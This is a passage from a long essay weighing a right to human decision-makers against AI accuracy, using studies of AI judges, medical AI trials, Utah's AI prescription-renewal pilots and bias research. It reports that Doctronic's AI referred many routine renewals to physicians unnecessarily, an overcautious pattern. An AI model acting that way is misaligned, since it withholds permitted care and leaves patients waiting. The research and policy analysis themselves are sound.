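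The philosopher Kathleen Creel and her co-authors propose setting such thresholds for each patient, according to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. Before the examination, patients would answer a short survey on how they feel about missed diagnoses and false alarms, and the doctor would combine their answers with the program's percentage. Focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected the alternatives that left the doctor out.

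Patients may want a doctor to explain a decision even when the machine would decide as well. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, a small study of heart care, 31 of 42 participants said it was important for a provider to explain how an AI result had led to a decision. One insisted on giving permission first even if the machine was "100% accurate in its dealings". But the doctor may not need to write the explanation. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of earlier studies, found that people often preferred answers written by AI. In one of those studies, evaluators chose the chatbot's answer over the physician's 78.6% of the time. A patient might reasonably want the AI's wording and a doctor in the room who can say whether she agrees with it.

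When two patients need the last intensive care bed, neither one's consent can settle who gets it. That puts allocation closer to sentencing, and Susienka's argument seems to require a person to look at both patients and choose. But if the two are equally ill and equally likely to recover, many people would call it fair for the hospital to draw lots, even though nobody bears the weight of choosing. They might even think it fairer than letting a doctor follow her sympathies. The losing patient's family seems to be owed a fair rule that some person is willing to defend, and somebody to tell them the result. AI could apply that rule without wronging them.

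Susienka lists refusal of coverage for a life-saving treatment among the decisions that a person should make and communicate. The insurer's physician usually isn't the patient's own doctor and so doesn't owe the duty that comes with that relationship, but the insurer still has power over the patient. Gene Lokken agreed to his plan's terms when he enrolled, but he never agreed to leave the nursing facility. Of these medical decisions, a refusal like his looks most like a criminal sentence. An approval hardly resembles one, and few patients would feel disrespected if a computer approved their coverage within a minute.

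### The price of a human decision

So far the human and the AI have decided equally well. Suppose instead that human decisions are slower and less accurate. In this invented example, 1,000 people ask an insurer to pay for nursing care, and 600 of them qualify. AI decides on the same day and makes 40 mistakes, wrongly approving 20 people and wrongly denying 20. Human reviewers take three months to work through all 1,000 cases and make 70 mistakes.

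| Who decides | Wrongly refused | Wrongly approved | Qualified patients who wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 20 | 20 | 0 | None |
| Humans decide every case | 42 | 28 | 600 | 3 months |
| AI decides, but 300 people choose a human | 27 | 22 | 180 | About 4 weeks |
| AI approves, and humans decide the rest | 1 | 47 | 20 | About 5 weeks |

The third row assumes that the 300 who choose a human are typical of the whole group. The fourth row assumes that reviewers are as accurate on the cases AI wouldn't approve as on other cases.

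Anyone who thinks the better decision-maker should decide will choose between these rows by their results. They could still reject the first row, because they might think 19 fewer wrongful refusals outweigh 27 more wrongful approvals and a short wait for 20 people. But they have to accept that human review of every case adds 30 mistakes and brings no benefit. They must apply the same reasoning to prison sentences, and would hand those over to AI even if that prevented only one mistake per thousand.

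Tasioulas and Susienka have to say what would justify the 30 extra mistakes. Human review causes one extra mistake for every 33 people who get it. If all 33 shared the harm equally, they might think a human decision was worth it. But one of them bears nearly all of it, and an 80-year-old woman who wrongly loses her care gets little comfort from the recognition given to 32 strangers. A defender of the right could accept these extra mistakes in prison sentencing but not in decisions about nursing care.

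The case for a human decision is even harder to make when it means a long wait. Susienka admits that AI may sometimes be the best option when the alternative is a late decision. She wants people to treat this as a compromise, because an institution that uses AI to clear a backlog has less reason to hire and train people. That seems right as a warning to governments, but it would not persuade someone who needs care now, or a defendant who spends three months in jail waiting for a human judge to release them.

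Letting people choose makes the added risk of error in human decisions easier to justify, because those who want a human decision mostly bear the extra risk of a wrongful refusal themselves. It also shortens the queue. Susienka wouldn't stop anyone from choosing an AI judge, and she gives the example of people whose country's courts have been biased against them. Some errors still harm others, as when a reviewer wrongly approves a claim that other members of the plan pay for.

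Supporters of augmentation will like the fourth row best, because it nearly eliminates wrongful refusals and almost nobody who qualifies has to wait. But they must justify accepting eight more mistakes than with AI alone, either by arguing that wrongful refusals are worse than other mistakes or that the 400 people whom the AI wouldn't approve deserve a human decision anyway. Their case also depends on the reviewers performing as well as the example assumes.

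### How fair people find AI judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, studied how people feel about AI judges. They gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a marijuana charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

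On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on average. A hearing raised the rating by about 0.3 points, as did a decision that people could understand. The researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story, and found a gap of 0.58 points. An algorithmic procedure with a hearing and an understandable decision was rated about as fair as a human one with neither.

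Tasioulas's contrast suggests that people should mind an AI judge much more in the manslaughter case than in the camera dispute, which depended on whether the lens had a smudge. The gap was 0.56 points in the manslaughter case and 0.35 in the camera dispute, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of the gap in the bail story came from particular beliefs about the algorithm. The belief that it was less accurate accounted for about 29% of the gap, and the belief that it was less thorough for 27%. The belief that it understood John less well accounted for only 12%, and the belief that he had less chance to speak for 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that can't be tested with the data. If they are roughly right, much of the demand for a human judge is a demand for accuracy and thoroughness, which better AI could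 provide. The four beliefs don't seem to explain the whole gap, though, so some participants may have objected to the AI for the reasons Tasioulas gives.

Two more recent studies added a human who consults AI. In one of them, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) told 264 people that a legal decision had been made by a human judge, an AI judge, or a human judge working with AI. Participants rated the AI judge as less fair but saw little difference between the other two.

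Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, found the same thing in two larger experiments with 7,651 participants. Some participants read about a thorough human review and others about a brief one, according to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, NJB's announcement of a seminar on the project. The human's presence closed the fairness gap even when the review was minimal. It did so completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

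The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Their result also complicates using public opinion to support Susienka's argument, because the rushed official satisfied most of the participants but bears almost none of the weight she thinks a defendant is owed.

Nearly all these participants were rating a stranger's case. Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, put participants closer to the defendant's position with a game in which players could contribute to a common good and be punished for breaking the rules. Rule-breakers preferred to be punished by an algorithm when their violation was serious and they didn't know how severe the penalty would be. Players rated human and algorithmic penalties as similarly fair, except that a human who chose a milder penalty seemed fairer. A game is very different from a prison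 sentence, but the result suggests that some offenders fear a human's discretion, unlike the offenders Dhami described, who preferred a human judge.

### What patients choose

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. An AI system would diagnose it from a photograph. Each participant made six choices, each between two visits that differed in the AI's accuracy, its training data, its official approvals and whether a clinician was present. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered.

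A clinician's presence made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit. Compared with AI that was worse than a general practitioner, AI that was as good as one added 19.1 points, and AI that was better than a specialist added 32.5. Having a clinician there therefore made more difference than improving the AI from a general practitioner's standard to better than a specialist's, which added 13.4 points. The visits were for a diagnosis, where Tasioulas expected people to be largely indifferent to the process. But people may have wanted the clinician to check the AI, which would mean they were still thinking about accuracy.

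*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use* reports a more direct test of the trade-off, in which patients preparing for surgery preferred worse information from a human doctor to better information from AI alone. The result calls for some caution because the paper's text and chart caption label the two options in opposite ways.

*Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) compared human and AI decisions about diagnosis and about allocating medical resources. In Rheumatology Republic's *Dignity over data*, Formosa says that people see AI as dehumanizing even when it reaches the same decision as a human. This parallels the robbers' case and supports Susienka. But Macquarie University's *How can humans keep their dignity, when handing decisions over to AI?* reports that people preferred a human for diagnosis and seemed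 less concerned about AI in allocation. Tasioulas's position suggests the reverse, since he thinks accuracy may be all that matters in a diagnosis but includes priority for treatment among the decisions that raise a right to a human decision.

Patients are more positive about AI when it assists a doctor. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62.0% of 12,652 patients were positive about facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis. Support was 79.7% among people who called themselves AI experts and 46.2% among those who said they knew nothing about AI. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* reviewed nine studies of who should provide care and found that most patients wanted a physician who uses AI. Some would trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate.

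Patients' preferences also depend on the task. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Self-Management*, patients favored AI for collecting and interpreting data but clinicians for treatment decisions. The stronger their relationships with their clinicians, the less they tended to want AI to decide on treatment, as we would expect if Susienka is right that relationships matter.

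### From a preference to a right

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) examines why people prefer human decision-makers even when algorithms do better. Cass Sunstein thinks many such preferences may be mistakes. People may believe that an expert knows something the algorithm doesn't, or they may forgive a doctor's error more readily than a program's. Some feel that certain decisions, such as bail or asylum, simply belong to people. Sunstein and Gaffe suspect that this feeling may be a moral rule of thumb that people apply without thinking it through.

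Sunstein and Gaffe borrow the phrase "tragedy of algorithm aversion" for what happens if people resist algorithms most when the stakes are highest. More patients would die and more defendants would go to jail unnecessarily because people took these decisions so seriously. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest showing people how much better the algorithm performs, which is a sensible way to test whether their preference rests on a false belief about accuracy. Someone who knows the figures and still wants a human judge may not be making a mistake, because they may care about more than accuracy.

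Sunstein and Gaffe also distinguish wanting to decide for oneself from wanting another human to decide. A patient who refuses to let a program choose her treatment may be defending her own control over her body. She might object just as strongly if a doctor chose for her, so her refusal supports requiring consent but is weak evidence for a right to a human decision-maker.

Tasioulas has a more general reason not to derive rights from surveys. Preferences can come from prejudice, false information or adapting to oppression, and he thinks that in ethics we have to ask what our preferences should be. Patients wouldn't have a right to a doctor of their own race even if 90% of them wanted one, and a defendant doesn't lose a right to a human judge because most citizens would be happy with AI. Unfavorable polls therefore don't undermine his position, but he also can't support it with favorable ones,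 or with what Dhami's offenders say they want.

Preferences still matter for policy. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia point out that people may be less willing to obey a court they think is unfair. A government might then keep human judges to encourage compliance, without believing that anyone has a right to them. Preferences also make a better case for letting people opt out of AI than for requiring a human in every case. The heart patient who wants to give permission even to a perfect machine can insist on doing so, while the next patient accepts the machine's decision. But an opt-out can't satisfy both of two patients competing for the last intensive care bed if one wants a doctor to choose and the other wants the program to.

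## How well AI decides in healthcare

In the invented insurance example, AI made 40 mistakes where human reviewers made 70. How real medical AI compares with clinicians depends partly on the setting in which researchers study it. Written cases give AI and clinicians the same facts and usually have a known answer, so they show which reasons better from those facts. However, someone has already chosen which facts to include. A trial with real patients can show whether a system gets the facts from someone who has forgotten the name of a pill, and whether that person ends up healthier. Routine use can reveal harms too rare to show up in a trial, but it seldom has a comparison group, so nobody knows how the same patients would have done with a doctor.

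### Cases on paper and patients played by actors

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a step-by-step test. The doctor or AI reads a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests that each have a price, and names the disease when ready. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model act as a panel of doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis. It got about 80% of the cases right, while 21 American and British doctors averaged about 20% and spent more on tests.

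The gap probably exaggerates the AI's lead, because the doctors had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and search engines they would normally consult on a baffling case. The journal also picks cases because they are baffling, and a system that does well on them might still order too many tests for someone with a cold.

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) compared AMIE, Google's language model for medical conversations, with 20 primary care doctors. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and described their symptoms by text chat to either AMIE or one of the doctors, so AMIE had to get the facts by questioning them. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. But doctors rarely meet patients by text chat, and an actor with a script is easier to question than someone who doesn't know which symptoms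 matter.

Google then tested AMIE on treatment, using 100 scenarios that each ran over several visits. Specialists judged its plans at least as good as those of 21 primary care doctors, and more precise about which treatments to give. Newer models have since replaced the ones in all these tests, so the scores are more likely to understate than overstate how well AI can now do in tests like these.

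### Diagnosis in real clinics

In 2026, Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported a trial of the chatbot AMIE with 100 real patients, who chatted with it before an urgent care appointment. The eventual diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases. Reviewers who didn't know which was which rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly overall as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money. A supervisor watched every chat and never had to stop one.

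AMIE had a smaller lead over doctors in this trial than it had with actors playing patients, or no lead. AMIE worked only from the chat, while the doctors also saw the patient, so we can't tell from the trial who would do better with the same information. AMIE also didn't decide any cases, because every patient went on to see a doctor.

Some AI has been making diagnoses by itself for years, in a much narrower task. In 2018, US regulators authorized a program now called LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes. A primary care clinic takes the photographs, and the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. No doctor has to read the images. In the trial behind the authorization, which enrolled 900 patients, the program correctly identified about 87% of those with the disease and about 91% of those without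 it. The researchers checked its results against expert graders' readings of better images, but did not compare it with the clinicians it would work beside.

A later trial measured whether patients got an eye exam at all, which may matter more to them. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an immediate AI eye exam or to the usual referral to a specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an exam within six months, compared with 22% of the others. The AI could help these patients without being better than a specialist, because most of the comparison group didn't see one in that time. Susskind makes the same point about the tenant who can't afford a lawyer.

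### The AI that renews prescriptions in Utah

Language models are starting to get the authority that the retina program has had since 2018. The best-documented case is a chatbot from the company Doctronic, which handles prescription renewals in Utah. The state can suspend particular rules for a company for a limited time to see whether its product is safe, which is called a regulatory sandbox.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, lets Doctronic's AI renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. The AI can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The about 190 drugs on its list still include blood thinners, antidepressants, diabetes drugs and birth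 control.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any lab tests due. If the guidelines support a renewal, it sends the prescription to the pharmacy. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, a physician decides. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

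Once physicians stop approving renewals in advance, the system is nearly the design in which AI can approve but only a human can refuse. But wrongly approving nursing care mostly costs money, while wrongly renewing a blood thinner can cause a hemorrhage. Wrongly refusing the renewal is also dangerous, because a patient who runs out may have a stroke, so it isn't obvious which mistake is more important for the AI to avoid.

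Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot came from 500 urgent care appointments held by video or phone. According to its proposal, which forms part of the agreement, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. In at least 18% of cases, the two disagreed on the diagnosis but agreed on the treatment. This is reassuring about treatment, unless the researchers defined agreement too loosely. Experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses preferred the AI's in 36.1% of them. However, the company's two founders co-wrote the study, and treating a new sore throat is different from managing blood pressure medication that a patient has taken for years.

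### When a physician steps in

Utah has since approved more pilots. Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic, planned to start using AI to renew prescriptions for antidepressants and similar drugs for stable patients by the end of 2026 (Constantin, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, 2026). Nolla Health's app goes further and can issue a first prescription for mild acne, choosing from creams and other topical treatments that the state approved in advance (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). In all three pilots, physicians check the AI's decisions less as it shows that it performs well.

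| Pilot | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | The first 250 patients | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | The first 250 requests | The next 1,000 requests | A random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | The first 100 patients | The next 500 patients, daily | A sample each week |

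The state later made Doctronic's first step harder to pass. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says each group of drugs now needs its own 250 physician-approved prescriptions before it can move to the next step. Otherwise, easy allergy renewals could have counted toward moving blood thinners forward as well. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

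The second step is less clear because Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, while the agreement requires physicians to review every case. For the first 1,000 patients without advance approval, that would mean either 100 reviews or 1,000.

Doctors objected well before the second step. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. This addressed the board's concern about how the pilot was running in April, but not what would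 happen once the reviews stopped.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah was "giving something that is not human a medical license" (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he wants the AI to pass tests as demanding as a doctor's training. The American College of Physicians (2026) likewise asked for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

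### What the pilot has found

The published results cover the first five months, when Doctronic's own physicians reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it.

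Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend about 720 renewals. The first physician would hesitate over about 65 of these, and about 22 of those would satisfy neither physician. The AI would refer the other 280 requests to a human. Physicians called 31% of such referrals overly cautious, so up to 87 patients would wait unnecessarily. Most of the AI's mistakes were overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune the system to approve more requests, which would presumably reduce unnecessary waits but might increase the number of renewals that satisfy neither physician.

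The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. A second physician reviewed only the cases the first had doubted, so this could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new heart drug and the AI didn't find it, both physicians could approve a dangerous renewal, and their approval would count in the AI's favor.

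Agreement with doctors is also limited by how often doctors disagree with each other. The state's slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed among themselves. This is the closest the pilot comes to comparing AI with clinicians, and it suggests that the AI is about as good as another doctor at this task, at least in doctors' judgment. It also makes the standard for Legion Health look odd, since its AI must reach more than 98% agreement in the first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of that standard, and apparently a human doctor might fail it too, unless renewing antidepressants for stable patients is much easier.

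After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that the disagreements posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk, and that outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses. But a physician reviewed the AI's decisions before they reached the pharmacy throughout this period, so the safety record reflects the physicians' work as well as the AI's. The sample is also small. A system that seriously harmed 1.2% of patients would have about a 5% chance of seriously harming none of the first 250. Ruling out a rate of about 0.24% with the same confidence would require no serious harm among the next 1,000 patients either.

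The state said it also had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only reports that people liked the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, blames 125,000 American deaths a year on people not taking their medicines, and attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles such as running out of refills. To find out whether the chatbot reduces those deaths, the state would have to compare the chatbot's users with similar patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way.

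Doctronic says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks about side effects every time might be an improvement. But a patient's own clinic has the medical record. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require Doctronic to have access to that record, and the state's slides later listed better use of records among the changes to the pilot. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points to another disadvantage of renewal by chatbot. Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring a patient in, and may then discover something unrelated to the drug, a benefit that an agreement rate would not measure.

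Stanford Law School also criticized the lack of a plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, which matters more than a few more months of the company's own figures.

### Insurance

Utah says companies must carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or insure themselves, before they enroll any patients. The signed Doctronic agreement is vaguer. It requires the company to protect the state from claims and to have the financial resources to use the technology responsibly. It also preserves patients' right to sue, but Stanford Law School noted in March that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

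A special requirement makes sense because a doctor's ordinary cover may not extend to AI that acts alone. Medical Protection, which defends and indemnifies doctors, helps members with problems involving AI only if a human still makes the decisions. Every Utah renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but in the last stage that physician may never have looked at it.

The public could also have learned something about the AI's risk from insurance premiums, since an insurer that expected the AI to harm many patients would charge a lot to cover it. But companies are allowed to insure themselves, so no outsider has to price the risk.

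### Where it stands in late 2026

Seven months into Doctronic's pilot in Utah, physicians were still approving every prescription renewal. In all the published results, the AI only advised physicians, although news reports describe it as renewing prescriptions. The pilot's first term ran to October 2026, and the state has to decide whether to extend it. Nolla's pilot opened in September, with physicians approving prescriptions for the first 100 patients. Utah has a careful process for giving a language model authority over treatment, but it has published almost no evidence about what happens once a model has that authority.

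### Mistakes that fall on some patients more than others

An average can hide a group for whom the AI works badly. Suppose a tenth of Doctronic's patients use it in Spanish, and physicians agree with 70% of the renewals it recommends for them but 93% of the rest. The overall rate would still be about 91%. Only 25 of the first 250 patients would be Spanish speakers, which is too few to measure the problem well. Utah plans to study effects on particular groups after the physicians have stepped back, but it would be safer to do this before.

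Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only how each described the patient's race, income, housing or sexuality. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients labeled as wealthy. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups, including gay and transgender patients, far more often than the symptoms justified. The study used written cases, and doctors have prejudices too, but a hospital could run the same test on any model before buying it.

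Programs that read images can be less accurate for some groups of patients, often because of the pictures they learned from. In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues found that programs for recognizing skin disease generally did worse on dark skin. Nolla, whose app works partly from photographs of faces, reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's treatment recommendations. That figure would be more useful if the company reported it separately for each skin tone.

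It also matters whether a program misses disease or raises false alarms. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) found that programs that read chest X-rays were more likely to miss disease in women, Black patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for those with low incomes. A radiologist who also reads every image may catch these errors, but if the program clears patients by itself, those it wrongly clears go home and are the least likely to learn of the mistake.

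### Diagnosis, treatment and allocation

It is getting hard to defend human diagnosis on grounds of accuracy when all the facts are already written down. The defense is better when somebody has to examine the patient or notice that the patient's account is inconsistent, and the Boston trial suggests that AI's advantage shrinks in those cases. A program with a narrow task can reasonably decide alone if it has been tested on the kinds of patients it will be used on. The case for letting it do so is strongest where the realistic alternative is no diagnosis, as it was for most of the young people referred to an eye specialist.

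Choosing a treatment is harder, because a plan that is good on paper may not suit the patient's budget or what they are willing to tolerate. The Boston doctors did better in roughly this area. Renewing a drug avoids much of this difficulty, since a patient and a clinician have already chosen it and the AI only has to check that nothing has changed. Good results in Utah would therefore support letting AI continue treatments, but would provide little evidence about whether it should choose between surgery and chemotherapy.

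None of these studies tested whether AI allocates scarce care better than people do. The best-known evidence is a cautionary study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) of software that American hospitals used to choose patients for a program of extra care. The software scored patients by predicted cost, which it estimated about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. More accurate cost predictions wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was to ration care by cost. Before anyone can measure whether AI gives the last bed to the right person, someone has to decide whether it should go to the sickest patient, the one most likely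 to recover or the one who has waited longest.

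## How well AI decides in law

Researchers caught the hospital software's mistake because they could find out how sick each patient was. Court decisions are harder to check, so anyone who wants to score an AI judge must first choose what counts as a right answer.

### What counts as a right answer

One way to score an AI judge is to count how often it predicts what real judges decided. Menezes-Neto and Clementino (2022) found that language models predicted the results of Brazilian federal appeals better than human experts did. But a program that perfectly predicted the decisions of the two San Francisco asylum judges would be as inconsistent as they are, so a high score may just mean that the program copies the judges' faults.

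Researchers can also write a case that has only one correct answer under the law and see who reaches it. This measures how well a judge follows the law, but not whether a good judge would have followed it in that case.

Bail decisions can be checked only for defendants who are released, because the court never learns which of the people it detained would have come back to court. Simple accuracy is also misleading when the event is rare. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a program that predicts nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time but can't help a court decide whom to detain.

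### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. The case closely follows a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the trial court convicted him of aiding its crimes. The question on appeal is whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically toward those crimes.

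The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant's attitude after the war, which was supposed to be legally irrelevant. Some judges received a precedent that made this proof unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and others received one that required it, which supported reversal. The defendant was either remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and ridiculed the tribunal.

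GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It couldn't process the whole trial judgment at once, so it worked from its own summaries. Spamann and Klöhn had also given the case to 91 law students. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
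| Remorseful | Conviction | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Remorseful | Reversal | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Unrepentant | Conviction | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Unrepentant | Reversal | 72% | 61% | 88% |

The judges were much harder on the unrepentant defendant, while GPT-4o and the students treated the two men about the same. The judges were also more likely to uphold the remorseful man's conviction when the precedent was on his side, which neither the precedent nor sympathy for him can explain. That result may be due to chance, since there were only about eight judges for each version.

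GPT-4o didn't follow precedent strictly either. When the precedent supported reversal, it still upheld the conviction about three times in four. It was free to do so because the precedent was persuasive, not binding. But Posner and Saran suspect it was biased toward agreeing with the lower court, which would be a serious fault in an appeal judge.

None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons, although it seems to have influenced them. Three wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their decision. GPT-4o made no such mistakes, but the judges had less than an hour, which may explain theirs. Tasioulas worries that an AI judge will offer a good legal justification that had nothing to do with its decision, and the human judges seem to have done roughly that.

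Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it to consider sympathy, its responses mentioned the remorseful man's efforts but treated them as irrelevant. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges should sometimes depart from the rules for moral or practical reasons, it upheld his conviction every time and gave policy arguments for the rule it applied. Newer models mostly behaved the same way, although Llama 4 Scout responded to sympathy.

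### A car accident in Kansas

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used a more ordinary case than a war crimes appeal, one that 61 federal judges had already decided in a study by Klerman and Spamann. A woman is severely injured while a friend is driving, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Under Kansas law she can collect only $250,000 of this, while under Nebraska law she can collect all of it. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

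Half of the versions are set in a Wyoming court, which follows a firm rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. The others are set in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both friends lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend was more likable.

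GPT-5 decided each of the eight versions 25 times and gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. The judges gave it 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges clearly favored the more likable person.

The size of that gap depends on South Dakota's standard having only one right answer, which Posner and Saran doubt. One judge chose Kansas because the friends had rented the car and crashed there, and the victim had been treated there. That seems like a reasonable use of a loose standard. Under Wyoming's firm rule, the judges followed the law about 77% of the time, averaged over the four versions, compared with about 45% under South Dakota's standard. GPT-5 was therefore still well ahead where the law was clear, but by about half as much as the headline figures suggest.

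The judges also worked under a 50-minute limit, without clerks or colleagues, so they may have made mistakes more often in the experiment than they do in court.

Other models show how quickly AI has improved at this task.

| Model | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
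| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. It apparently always applied the law of the state where the friends lived. It would have done well on a test that measured only consistency.

### Is a strict judge a better judge?

Posner points out that law students, like GPT-5, stick to the rules, and he doesn't conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" On this view, experienced judges have learned when a rule would produce a bad result, while language models have learned only the official account in judgments and textbooks, in which judges just apply the law.

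The damages case gives this some support. The judges applied the Kansas limit 31% of the time, less often than the 46% the law seemed to require. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. The experiment took place in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the real limit because it violated the right to a jury trial. Courts in other states have rejected similar limits for other reasons, including inadequate compensation. If every judge had been as strict as GPT-5, people might have taken longer to question those laws, which is close to what Crootof fears.

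But the comparison with students doesn't show that strictness is a fault. Students lack experience with difficult witnesses and angry lawyers, but neither experiment required it. On a purely written question, students may have read the precedent more carefully than the judges did. The judges' departures from the law in the war crimes case also don't seem very wise, since precedent seemed to push them in the wrong direction. If the judges thought remorse should count, they could have said so and let a higher court review the argument.

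Strictness also has some value for people who rely on the law. A driver who buys insurance based on the Kansas limit loses that protection if a judge doesn't apply the limit because they dislike it. Tasioulas thought AI had its best chance on this kind of consistency, and GPT-5's results support his view. Whether it's good to be judged this strictly depends largely on how good the laws are, and on whether anyone who can change a bad law hears about the people it harms.

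Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three language models with ordinary people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People weighed the rule against the fairness of the result. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to be fair. Asking the models to give reasons made little difference.

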